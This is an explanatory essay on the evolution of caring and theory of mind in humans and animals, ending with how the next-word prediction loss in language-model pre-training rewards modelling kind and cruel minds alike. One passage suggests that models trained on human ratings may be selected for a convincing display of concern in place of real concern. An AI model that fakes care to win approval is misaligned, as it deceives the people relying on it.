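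Some African mole-rat species are solitary, while others breed cooperatively in large colonies. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* reports that the social species had neither larger brains nor more forebrain neurons than the solitary ones. The researchers suggest that group life favours larger brains only when it involves Machiavellian dealings that affect individuals' reproductive success. This is consistent with the evidence from marmosets, which cooperate closely but show no detectable theory of mind.

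### Returning favours

Unrelated animals sometimes help one another, and cleverness alone doesn't explain why. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that such helping can spread through **reciprocity**, in which individuals help those who help them in return.

Suppose Tom covers a meeting for Mara. It costs him 1 unit of effort and saves her 5. If she later does the same for him, each of them is 4 units better off. Mara could do better still by accepting his help and never returning it, but Tom would then stop helping her. If the chance of another round is always $w$, they can expect $1/(1-w)$ rounds in total. Returning favours therefore earns her $4/(1-w)$, while cheating earns her 5 once. Returning them pays better if $w$ is more than 0.2. For any cost $c$ and benefit $b$, the condition is

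$$w > \frac{c}{b}$$

The condition for reciprocal altruism to evolve resembles Hamilton's rule, with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. Individuals do better under reciprocity if they remember favours and drop partners who cheat. Trivers thought that gratitude, sympathy and guilt had evolved to regulate such exchanges. He also expected selection to favour people who could fake these emotions.

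### Reputation

People also help strangers whom they may never meet again. In **indirect reciprocity**, the return comes from someone else, who has heard that the helper is generous. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled this in 1998. They found that it can sustain cooperation only if

$$q > \frac{c}{b}$$

where $q$ is the probability of knowing another person's reputation.

A simple version of the model has two types of people. Helpers help everyone except those they know to be cheats, and cheats help nobody. When two helpers meet, each gains $b$ and loses $c$. A cheat who meets a helper loses nothing, and has a probability $1-q$ of gaining $b$ because the helper doesn't know about the cheating. In a population of helpers, a cheat therefore does worse than the helpers if $b - c > b(1-q)$, which simplifies to the condition above.

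With $c = 1$ and $b = 5$, the threshold is 0.2. The table shows what happens as $q$ falls.

| Chance of knowing a reputation ($q$) | Helper's payoff among helpers | Cheat's payoff among helpers | Share of helpers needed for helping to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.75 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | Cannot spread |
| 0.1 | 4 | 4.5 | Cannot spread |

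The last column matters because helpers waste effort on cheats they don't recognise. Even when $q$ is above the threshold, helping dies out if too few people do it. So the formula explains how cooperation can last once it is common, but not how it began. Kinship or shared child-rearing could have started it.

Anything that makes people anonymous, such as large groups or frequent contact with strangers, lowers $q$, and talking raises it. In a sample of conversations Dunbar analysed, people spent about 60% of the time on relationships and personal experiences. He suggests that language evolved because it lets people learn what others are like faster than by watching them. In a small community with language, a cheat would find it hard to stay unknown.

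Reputation also gives people new uses for theory of mind. If Tom refuses to help a known cheat, someone who sees only the refusal may conclude that he is selfish. A fair judge has to work out why he refused, and Tom has to anticipate what others will think. But indirect reciprocity rewards him only for help that people hear about, so he loses 1 and gains nothing from a kindness that nobody discovers.

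### Choosing partners

Selection for caring makes more sense when people can choose whom to work with, which biologists call **partner choice**. In Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera's account of early foraging, partners who knew they needed each other to succeed began to evaluate one another, and these evaluations eventually became moral judgements. Someone choosing a partner wants to know how that person has behaved, but also how they will behave when cheating is safe.

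The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that sincere emotions can benefit the people who have them. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a friend won't do it even when nobody could find out. They miss some opportunities as a result, but if others can recognise the disposition, it also brings them partners that a more calculating person would lose.

Suppose a sincere person gets 4 units from a partnership, and someone willing to cheat in secret could get 5. If people detect insincerity with probability $d$ and refuse to work with anyone they detect, an insincere person gets $5(1-d)$ on average. The sincere person gets more when $d$ is above 0.2. The arithmetic is the same as for reputation, but here people have to detect a disposition rather than rely on a record of past acts.

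Frank thought detection was possible because people can't fully control the expressions, voices and postures that go with emotions. In 1993 he, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published experiments in which strangers talked before privately choosing to cooperate or defect in a game for money. After half an hour together, they predicted one another's choices better than chance, though far from perfectly.

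Sincerely caring about others may also be easier to keep up than a perfect act, because a person who cares doesn't have to keep judging whether anyone could find them out. A calculating person who misjudges this even once can lose a valuable friendship.

### Is it enough to look caring?

Other theorists think that selection favours only the appearance of caring. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist,' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Partners can respond only to what they perceive, so if a convincing display of concern attracts as many partners as real concern and requires less sacrifice, selection will favour the display. This worry also applies to language models trained on human ratings, because those ratings play a role similar to reputation.

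Better detection also creates pressure for better acting. Trivers added that people may deceive others more successfully if they first deceive themselves. Someone could then honestly believe they cared about a friend, yet reliably find reasons not to help when helping brought no credit.

What reputation selects for depends mainly on how reliably and easily people can detect insincerity. Checking takes time and may offend a good friend. If nearly everyone is sincere, few people will bother to check, so fakers will do well and become more common. Once they are common, checking becomes worthwhile again. The likely result is a mixture of sincere people and fakers, or of sincere and strategic motives within one person.

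The rival view is also weaker if caring did not have to evolve from nothing. Batson suggests that people already had a capacity to care from raising children. If so, selection only had to extend it to partners, which may have been easier than evolving an elaborate pretense of caring. Partner choice would then explain why concern for unrelated adults persisted, though not where it came from.

### Children, chimpanzees and pictures of eyes

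If people help only to look good, they should stop when nobody is watching, while people who care should keep helping. Even people who care might help more when watched, because they also like to be well thought of.

In 2012, Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello gave five-year-old children and chimpanzees opportunities to help another individual and to steal, sometimes alone and sometimes in front of a member of their own group. The children shared more and stole less when another child was watching. The chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not they were being watched.

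This suggests that children start managing their reputations by about age five, and that living in complex groups is not enough to produce the habit. The result for chimpanzees is less conclusive, because they may care about their reputations in situations that the experiment didn't reproduce. The children were sensitive to being watched, but reputation may not have been their only reason for sharing.

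Researchers have looked for a subtler sign of the same concern in adults, the **watching eyes effect**. If reputation has shaped human psychology deeply enough, even a picture of eyes might make people behave better. In 2006 Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put a picture above an honesty box in a university coffee room for ten weeks, alternating weekly between eyes and flowers. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social* lists further positive results, including more donations to charity, less litter on cafeteria tables and fewer bicycle thefts.

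*No Evidence for the Watching-Eyes Effect on Human Impulsivity* describes a laboratory study in which participants played a dictator game, where one person decides how to divide money with another. Participants gave more when they saw eyes, and their questionnaire answers linked the increase to concern about reputation, not fear of punishment.

Larger studies have cast doubt on the effect for generosity. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined earlier experiments in two meta-analyses, one with more than 2,700 participants and the other with more than 19,000. They found no evidence that images of eyes made people give more or made them more likely to give at all. In *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (2021), Rotella, Sparks and colleagues considered whether earlier results were mixed because eyes influence only some people, particularly those who are usually less generous, but they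 failed to replicate the basic effect.

Asking people to imagine eyes hasn't reliably made them give more. In *Watching eyes effect*, Lv, Shen and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in giving between people who imagined eyes and people who imagined flowers. A 2025 study, *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger*, found an increase when the recipient was a charity but not when it was a stranger.

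There is better evidence that images of eyes reduce bad behaviour. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* (2020) cites a meta-analysis in which they did so reliably. That analysis, published by Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox in 2019, covered 15 experiments and found that the images reduced the risk of acts such as littering and theft by about 35%. People may take the eyes as a warning that someone is guarding the place, which would deter theft without making anyone kinder.

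People donate more when a real person is watching, so the failure of pictures to increase generosity doesn't show that reputation is unimportant. It does count against the idea that human generosity is so closely tied to reputation that a drawing can trigger it.

People also give when there is little reputation to gain. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of dictator games found that participants gave away about 28% of the money on average, although many of the games were anonymous and the recipient usually had no way to respond. This is hard to explain if people care only about how they look. The giving is still weak evidence of caring, because participants may worry about what the experimenter thinks, or may follow habits of fairness learned where others can see how they behave.

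## Do people and animals that read minds well also care more?

Evolution could have favoured theory of mind and caring for separate reasons, or one could have led to the other. If theory of mind leads to caring, people who read minds well should generally care more, and animals without a theory of mind should show little sign of caring. Psychologists have compared the two traits in thousands of people. They can't observe motives directly, so most of their studies measure prosocial behaviour or ask people what they feel.

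### Kind children, liars and bullies

*Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children who did better on theory-of-mind tests also tended to be more prosocial. The correlation was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so less than 4% of the variation in one trait goes with variation in the other. If both traits follow a bell curve, a child in the top half for theory of mind has about a 56% chance of being in the top half for prosocial behaviour.

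The link was similar for helping, cooperating and comforting, and slightly stronger in children aged six and over. It was about as strong for tests about thoughts as for tests about emotions, although one might have expected understanding emotions to be more closely tied to kindness.

Results vary a good deal between studies. *Theory of Mind and Young Children's Behaviour* found the link in girls but not in boys, and cites an earlier study that found it only in boys. Imuta and colleagues found a link of about the same strength in both, so these differences may be little more than chance. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* found a difference by age. A stranger asked children and adolescents to do an extra task and told them they were free to refuse. Better theory of mind went with more helping among children but less among adolescents.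 Perhaps the adolescents were better at judging that nobody would mind if they refused.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that understanding minds makes children kind. Kind children may have more friends, and so more practice at working out what other people think. Or children who speak well may both do better on the tests and get on better with others.

Theory of mind also helps children deceive others. In a 2015 study, Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues gave theory-of-mind training to some three-year-olds who hadn't yet learned to deceive an opponent in a hiding game. After several sessions, these children began to deceive more often than those who had practised something else. Because this was an experiment, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation with kindness.

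Bullies also complicate the link between reading minds and caring. In 1999 Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham challenged the idea that bullies are socially clumsy. They tested children aged seven to ten on stories about what characters think and feel. The ringleaders did better than their followers, their victims and the children who stood up for victims. The later *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Theory of Mind and Aggression* covers 83 studies of 41,650 people. Aggressive people had slightly weaker theory of mind, with a correlation of −0.15, but bullying had no association with theory of mind, which suggests that the typical bully understands other people about as well as anyone else does.

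### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, shallow emotions, impulsiveness and a habit of manipulating others. People in the general population have these traits to varying degrees. According to a long-standing view, people with psychopathy know perfectly well what others feel but don't share or care about those feelings.

In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), Jones, Happé and colleagues tested this view on 96 boys aged 9 to 16. The boys heard a story in which a boy hides chocolate, unaware that a girl is watching him through the window. They had to say where he thinks she will look for it. They also described short films in which cartoon triangles seem to trick each other. Boys with psychopathic tendencies did not differ significantly from a comparison group on these tasks, but they gave lower ratings when asked how much they would care about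 making a victim feel bad. Boys who behaved badly but weren't callous gave normal ratings, so bad behaviour alone doesn't explain the difference.

The study included only 21 boys with psychopathic tendencies, so it could easily have missed a small weakness in theory of mind. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and did find one, with a correlation of −0.126 between psychopathic traits and theory of mind. By the same arithmetic as for the children, someone in the top half for psychopathic traits has about a 46% chance of being in the top half for theory of mind. The weakness was similar on tests about thoughts and about emotions.

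Song and colleagues therefore doubt that psychopathic people manipulate others through superior insight. Psychopathic people's flattery can be exaggerated and shallow, and they may be guessing what others think. However, Dolan (2025), in *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability*, reports a study in which adults who scored higher on "meanness" did better on a theory-of-mind test.

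*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) compares theory of mind with affective empathy, using 477 sets of results from 142,692 people. People high in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower than others on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on theory of mind. Groups chosen for antisocial behaviour scored only 0.11 lower on affective empathy but 0.43 lower on theory of mind. Much antisocial behaviour may therefore have more to do with misunderstanding people than with coldness towards them.

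People can also share others' feelings (affective empathy) and still care less about them. *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* (Petrova, 2026) describes Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards's survey of 300 adults. Egocentric people reported less concern for others, but said they understood and shared others' feelings about as much as anyone else. Callous people reported less concern and less sharing of feelings. The survey relied on self-reports, and a question about callousness is similar to a question about concern.

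Some researchers doubt that psychopathic people lack empathy. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review in which Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues examined 66 studies that used the standard clinical checklist for psychopathy. Of 1,672 results, 89% were not statistically significant. The reviewers found little evidence that people with high scores differ from others in their capacity for empathy.

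It is hard to tell a small effect from none with a count like this. The studies averaged about 87 participants, but Song and colleagues calculated that a study needs about 388 to have an 80% chance of detecting an association as weak as the one they found, so most studies would miss it even if it were real. But Larsen's group also found that studies with more statistical power had a slightly higher share of non-significant results, when a real effect should produce a lower share. The review by Larsen's group is a good reason to distrust the popular picture of the psychopath as someone with no feeling for anyone. The evidence for a deficit in affective empathy is also partly circular, because the checklist counts callousness and lack of empathy towards the diagnosis.

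Findings differ on whether people who have harmed others and feel no remorse have a slightly weaker theory of mind or no weakness at all. Either way, any weakness is too small to explain their callousness.

### Ability or inclination?

People may be able to feel with others yet seldom do it. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and a control group while they watched clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. According to TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, the researchers first asked participants to watch the clips as they would a favourite film, then to watch again and try to feel what the people in the clips were feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in the same ways to see which brain areas responded when they felt the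 touch themselves.

During ordinary viewing, these areas responded less in the offenders than in the control group. When the offenders tried to empathise, most of the difference disappeared. Meffert's team concluded that people with psychopathy can respond to others' experiences but don't do so spontaneously. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this plausible but somewhat speculative, because the evidence is entirely neural. If a brain area is active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain, its activity may reflect that something important is happening rather than a shared feeling.

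A larger study was less encouraging. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), Decety, Chen and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of everyday injuries, such as a finger caught in a door. Prisoners high in psychopathy had typical brain responses when they imagined the injury happening to themselves, but atypical responses when they imagined it happening to someone else. The amygdala and insula, which take part in emotional responses, were less active in men with more callous and manipulative traits. Among the most psychopathic men, those traits also predicted activity in the ventral striatum, an area involved in reward. This may mean that some of them enjoyed imagining another person's injury, but the area also responds to things that are striking without being enjoyable.

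Different instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Meffert's participants tried to feel what another person felt, whereas Decety's only had to imagine the injury happening to someone else, which people can do without sympathy.

Behavioural tests also suggest that inclination matters. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that, across several studies, people high in psychopathic traits do about as well as others when a task tells them to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse when it doesn't. In one such task, by Lindsay Drayton and colleagues, participants counted the dots they could see in a picture of a room. A figure in the room sometimes faced only some of the dots. Most people slow down when the figure sees a different number, even though its view is irrelevant. Prisoners high in psychopathy slowed down less.

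Encouraging empathy can also change how offenders treat others. In *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders* (Mayer et al., 2018), violent offenders and a control group watched videos that were either neutral or meant to arouse empathy, and after each one they divided money with another person. The offenders gave less overall, but both groups gave substantially more after the empathy videos. However, these offenders had no consistent deficit on the empathy measures, so the result may not apply to people with severe psychopathy.

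If these findings hold up, a test in which people are told to work out someone's feelings measures their ability to do so, but it may be a poor measure of whether they notice those feelings unprompted or would do anything about them.

### Autism

The 21 autistic boys in the study by Jones and colleagues had more difficulty than the comparison group in working out what the characters thought, but they reported just as much concern for victims. Popular accounts have sometimes described autistic people as lacking empathy, usually by confusing theory of mind with caring.

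*Dissecting empathy* found a similar contrast in 110 adults from the general population. Those with more autistic traits were weaker at perspective-taking but resonated with others' emotions just as much. Those with more psychopathic traits resonated less but were no worse at perspective-taking. Most of these adults would not have had a diagnosis of autism or psychopathy, so the study doesn't show how autistic people compare with others.

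An autistic person who doesn't notice that a colleague is upset may seem cold. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when autistic people have enough information to identify someone's point of view, they show as much concern as other people do. If Mara told an autistic colleague that she was losing her job, he might well be as sorry as Tom is, even if he hadn't guessed it from her smile.

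Some autistic people report weaker emotional responses to others. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found that the brain's response to another person's pain depended on alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, not on autism itself. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, but many of them don't have it, and some non-autistic people do.

The difficulty in reading minds may also be partly mutual, which the sociologist Damian Milton called the "double empathy problem" in 2012. In 2016, Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles to express mental states, much like the triangles in the films Jones and colleagues used. Non-autistic viewers were worse at interpreting the animations made by autistic people than those made by non-autistic people. Autistic people may get low scores on tests that non-autistic people wrote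 and acted in partly because they have to read an unfamiliar kind of mind.

Comparing autism with psychopathy shows that people can have difficulty working out what others think without caring less about them. The two aren't exact opposites, though, because autistic people vary widely and many pass standard theory-of-mind tests.

### Consolation in voles

Animals provide a more extreme test, because many species, including the food-sharing marmosets, show no sign of theory of mind.

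Consolation is friendly contact that a bystander offers to an individual in distress. *Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation* notes that researchers long thought only animals with complex minds, such as apes, dolphins and elephants, console others, but have since found consolation in rats and voles.

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues separated pairs of voles and gave one member of some pairs mild electric shocks. After the pairs were reunited, voles groomed partners that had been shocked more than partners that had only been separated. *A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep, stress* adds that the observers' fear and bodily stress came to match the distressed vole's, as one would expect if they had caught its emotion. Burkett's team found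 that voles consoled animals they knew but not strangers, and that the consoling stopped when the researchers blocked receptors for the hormone oxytocin in one brain region.

Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues (2022), in *Helping behavior in prairie voles*, tested a more practical kind of help. One vole was soaking in water, and another could open a door to let it into a dry area. The helpers got faster at opening the door over the sessions, but not when the other vole was dry, so company alone was apparently not enough of a reward. Voles without working oxytocin receptors learned more slowly and took less interest in the wet animal.

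These findings suggest that a hormonal system for attachment can make one animal respond helpfully to another's distress without understanding beliefs. Nobody knows whether the vole wants its companion to be well. Grooming and opening doors might also relieve the helper's own stress, in which case the helper would be acting more from personal distress than from caring.

### Do rats rescue each other or want company?

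Experiments since the 1950s have shown rats reacting to another rat's distress, but these reactions may not show concern for the other rat. *Validating Rat Model of Empathy for Pain* describes an early study by Russell Church, in which rats stopped pressing a bar for food while another rat was receiving electric shocks. They may just have been too frightened to eat. In a later experiment, by George Rice and Priscilla Gainer, rats pressed a bar to lower a squealing rat hanging from a hoist. They may have been trying to stop an unpleasant sound, since J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley showed in 1963 that rats would also press a bar to turn off white noise.

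In the best-known study, from 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube that could be opened only from outside. Over about two weeks, most of the free rats learned to open the tube, and they got faster at it. They rarely opened a tube that was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate chips, they opened both and often left some of the chocolate for the other rat. They also kept freeing cagemates when the tube opened into a separate compartment, so that the two couldn't meet.

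Alan Silberberg and colleagues objected in 2014 that the rats might only want company. The rats in the original study had already had a chance to learn that opening the tube brought a companion, and they may have kept opening it out of habit. In Silberberg's version, some rats started in a setup that prevented contact, and they did not readily learn to free their partners. They freed them faster once doing so led to contact.

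Wanting company explains much of the behaviour, but perhaps not all of it. In 2016 Bartal and colleagues gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety. The rats still opened a tube to get chocolate but did not learn to free a cagemate. If rats freed cagemates only for company, the drug should have had less effect. The result suggests that a rat helps because another's distress upsets it, which would be affective empathy. It doesn't establish that the rat cares about the other, because a rat that helps only to calm itself would also have no reason to help when already calm.

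Experience affects which rats a rat will help. Bartal's group found in 2014 that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. After living with a single rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed members of that strain but not of their own. These findings fit the view in *Empathy is not in our genes* that social experience can redirect empathy.

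### Telling people to imagine how someone feels

The best case for a causal link comes from experiments in which people deliberately take someone's perspective. In 1982 Miho Toi and Dan Batson played students a recorded interview with Carol, a student who had broken both legs in a car accident and was falling behind in class. Some listeners tried to imagine how Carol felt, while others tried to stay objective and focus on the information. The researchers then gave the listeners a chance to help Carol catch up.

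They also varied how easily the students could avoid Carol. Some expected to see her in class every week, and others believed she would be studying at home. Students who would never see her had little reason to help if they mainly wanted to relieve their own discomfort, but they still had a reason if they cared about her.

| Instruction | Would see Carol in class | Would not see Carol |
|---|---|---|
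| Stay objective | 76% helped | 33% helped |
| Imagine how Carol feels | 81% helped | 71% helped |

The instruction made little difference when the students expected to see Carol, but it more than doubled helping when they did not. Batson and his colleagues then tested other selfish explanations, such as wanting praise or avoiding guilt, and usually found that concern predicted help even where those motives should have been weak.

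In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that when people imagine someone's feelings, they may start to see that person as part of themselves, so that helping is not entirely selfless. In their studies, concern no longer predicted most kinds of help once they accounted for this sense of "oneness". Batson's group disputed the measurements, and the disagreement is hard to settle because people usually feel concern for the same individuals they feel close to.

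In 2020 William McAuliffe and colleagues combined experiments of this type and compared the effects of each instruction with no instruction at all. Telling people to stay objective lowered their concern, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings did not significantly raise it. So part of the contrast in studies like Toi and Batson's probably comes from people holding back sympathy they would otherwise have felt. Instructions to empathise may have more effect on people who don't do so spontaneously, as Meffert's study suggests.

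Decety and colleagues cite a study in which thinking about another person's feelings produced more concern and more help than thinking about their thoughts. In a competition, taking someone's perspective can make people more selfish. Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman found in 2006 that when members of competing groups considered one another's viewpoints, they took more of a shared resource because they expected the others to be greedy.

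Caring can also come before perspective-taking. Batson and colleagues reported in 2007 that people who already valued someone's welfare took that person's perspective without instructions and felt more concern as a result. Some of the weak correlation in children may arise because caring leads them to take an interest in other minds.

### What theory of mind adds

Voles can console each other without much understanding because distress is easy to detect and grooming is nearly always welcome. Many needs are harder to identify. In 2012 Shinya Yamamoto, Tatyana Humle and Masayuki Tanaka gave chimpanzees a choice of seven objects to pass to a neighbour, who needed either a stick or a straw to get juice. Chimpanzees that could see the neighbour's problem usually chose a suitable tool. When a panel blocked their view, they passed objects just as willingly but no longer chose the right one. Working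 out the neighbour's goal takes a simpler form of theory of mind than understanding a false belief.

The evidence from people and animals best supports the view that theory of mind guides caring but does not reliably create it. Someone who already cares can use it to recognise a hidden need or to see that help would be unwelcome. Understanding others can also arouse concern, especially when people attend to the feelings of someone they have no reason to compete with, but a person can understand others well and still feel little for them.

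## What does training on text reward, compared with human evolution?

Many pressures acted on human ancestors at once, and researchers have to infer them from fossils, living animals and experiments. Pre-training applies one pressure, to predict text, and the formula for it fits on one line, so anyone can check which traits it favours.

### The prediction loss

The pre-training loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. (Strictly speaking, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives the standard formula for the loss:

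$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_{\theta}(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})\right]$$

Here $x_{1:k}$ is the text so far, $x_{k+1}$ is the next word, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that word. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the right word a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that gives it a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61.

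Suppose a training story is about a woman whose brother is at sea. A letter arrives in a stranger's handwriting. She reads it, sits down on the stairs and begins to cry. One model has learned which words tend to follow "begins to" but doesn't track the woman's feelings. It spreads its probability over many verbs and gives "cry" 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. Another model tracks her feelings, predicts from them that the news is terrible and gives "cry" 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. Tracking her feelings lowers the loss by 1.10, so training adjusts the weights toward doing so.

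*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites this objective as a reward, as if the model were choosing each word. The reward for choosing the word in the text is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, which is 5 for "cry" at a probability of 0.2 and about 1.7 at 0.6. Every other word gets zero, however kind or hurtful it would have been. Those words become less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

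The model's predictions also don't change what comes next in the training text. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains, the correct answers are the same text shifted by one word. Under this method, called teacher forcing, the model always receives the real text so far, whatever it predicted. The woman on the stairs cries even if the model predicted that she would laugh. During human evolution, by contrast, an infant's smile could change whether anyone fed the infant.

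### Kind and cruel characters

Suppose another story is about a boy who has slammed a desk lid on a classmate's fingers. He hears the scream, leans closer and begins to smile. A model that ignores his character gives "smile" a probability of 0.2. A model that has picked up that he enjoys other people's pain gives it 0.6. The losses are again 1.61 and 0.51, so the second model's loss is lower by the same 1.10.

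The loss therefore rewards accurate models of kind and cruel people alike. It has no term for the welfare of the woman, the injured classmate or anyone who might use the model later.

A model whose predictions leaned towards kindness would do worse. Suppose that boys like this one smile in 60% of such stories, apologise in 20% and do something else in the rest. A model whose probabilities match these frequencies has an average loss of 0.95. A model that expects an apology 60% of the time and a smile 20% of the time has an average loss of 1.39. A model that made the opposite mistake and expected cruelty from kind characters would incur the same penalty.

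Experiments with real models are consistent with this. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text and were better at recognising toxicity. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the models' internal activity. These were slightly but reliably more accurate for a model trained partly on 4chan text, which suggests that it had formed a clearer concept of toxicity.

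Learning to predict cruelty gives a model the means to produce it, but that clearer concept can also help developers remove it. When Li and his colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity to suppress toxicity, models trained with some 4chan text ended up less toxic than the model trained on clean text alone.

Models also learn warmth and hostility together. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had language models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". Of the 56 models that could simply continue these openings, 52 favoured "we" and 50 showed hostility towards "they". Overall, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In the human web text used for comparison, the figures were 68% and 70%.

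The models in that study, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, are old, but a further experiment showed that the models' biases depended on what people had written. After extra training on posts by American Democrats and Republicans, some of the smaller models became far more partisan, with figures of 361% and 550%. When the researchers removed both the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the posts, one model's biases fell to about their original level or below.

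### Why prediction favours modelling minds

Although the loss does not depend on anyone's welfare, it strongly favours theory of mind, because people wrote most of the text and much of it is about people. For example, in *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a model with only pre-training the opening of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing it himself. In the model's continuation, David has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions, and he writes her a lukewarm reference.

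To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what Linda and David each want and what Linda doesn't know. Because she doesn't know it, she will probably thank David for the reference, be puzzled when she doesn't get the job and be furious if she finds out why. A model that represents her ignorance can therefore lower its loss at many later points in the story. Memorised phrases would help much less, since few stories have exactly this plot.

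Representing emotions also helps a model predict text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out that a frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. They expect models to learn about hunger, tiredness and physical discomfort too. These physical examples make it easier to see that representing a state is different from being in it, because few people would conclude that a model that represents hunger is hungry.

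A model that uses a shortcut gets the same loss as one that works out mental states the way people do, if it predicts the text equally well. Similarly, a four-year-old may pass a false-belief task without thinking about beliefs. But human writing contains so many different situations that crude shortcuts will often fail.

Training on text is likely to produce a particularly detailed model of caring, because people write about caring so often. They write letters of condolence, ask strangers how to comfort a grieving friend and describe nights spent beside a sick child. Novelists also state what their characters are thinking, which nobody can observe in real life. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues that human writing carries so much information about how people signal approval, irony and unease that models reliably reproduce these distinctions.

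Training on text even rewards a model for learning the difference between caring and pretending to care. Suppose two nephews visit a rich aunt every Sunday, one because he loves her and the other because he wants her house. Their conversation may be almost identical until she changes her will and the second nephew stops coming. A model that can distinguish the two motives will predict the rest of the story better, but its loss will be the same whether or not it cares about the aunt.

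### Which evolutionary pressures have a counterpart?

The pressures that may have made human ancestors more caring came from their children, their relatives and the people they worked with. The table compares these pressures with those of pre-training alone, because later training on human ratings adds others.

| Pressure | Role in human evolution | Counterpart in pre-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Dependants | Carers who fed helpless children left more descendants. | None. Nobody's survival depends on a prediction. |
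| Relatives | Genes for helping kin spread when $rb > c$. | None. The model has no kin whose success would preserve its weights. |
| Repeated partners | People who treated their partners well were more likely to keep them. | None. The people in the text can't respond to the model. |
| Costs borne by the helper | Helping used up food, time and safety, which limited how much of it could evolve. | None. Predicting a sacrifice costs no more than predicting a theft. |
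| Benefits returned | Favours and a good reputation repaid helpers. | Only a loose one. Accuracy lowers the loss, whether or not the words would help anyone. |
| Penalties for deceit | Cheats lost partners when people found them out. | Only a penalty for inaccuracy. A model does best when it predicts a liar's lies correctly. |
| A body with needs of its own | Hunger, pain and fear gave people a stake in what happened to them and first-hand knowledge of what others feel. | None. The model learns descriptions of hunger but doesn't need food. |

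Evolution could select against caring, because a person who gave away too much food had fewer surviving children. Pre-training doesn't penalize caring in this way. If a model cared about people and this never affected its predictions, its loss would stay the same, so training would put no direct pressure on the model to lose the caring or to develop it in the first place. If the caring did distort the predictions, for example by making cruel characters too nice, training would reduce the distortion.

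Unlike humans, language models have no body, and this difference may matter for empathy. Currie argues in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* that ChatGPT has no humanlike interests and no needs that anyone could meet. A creature with needs can learn what pain is by being hurt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this point to empathy in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They suggest that human ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and that this process was not fully separate from their own feelings. This would explain why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. A language model has no pain signals and doesn't start training with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain from scratch.

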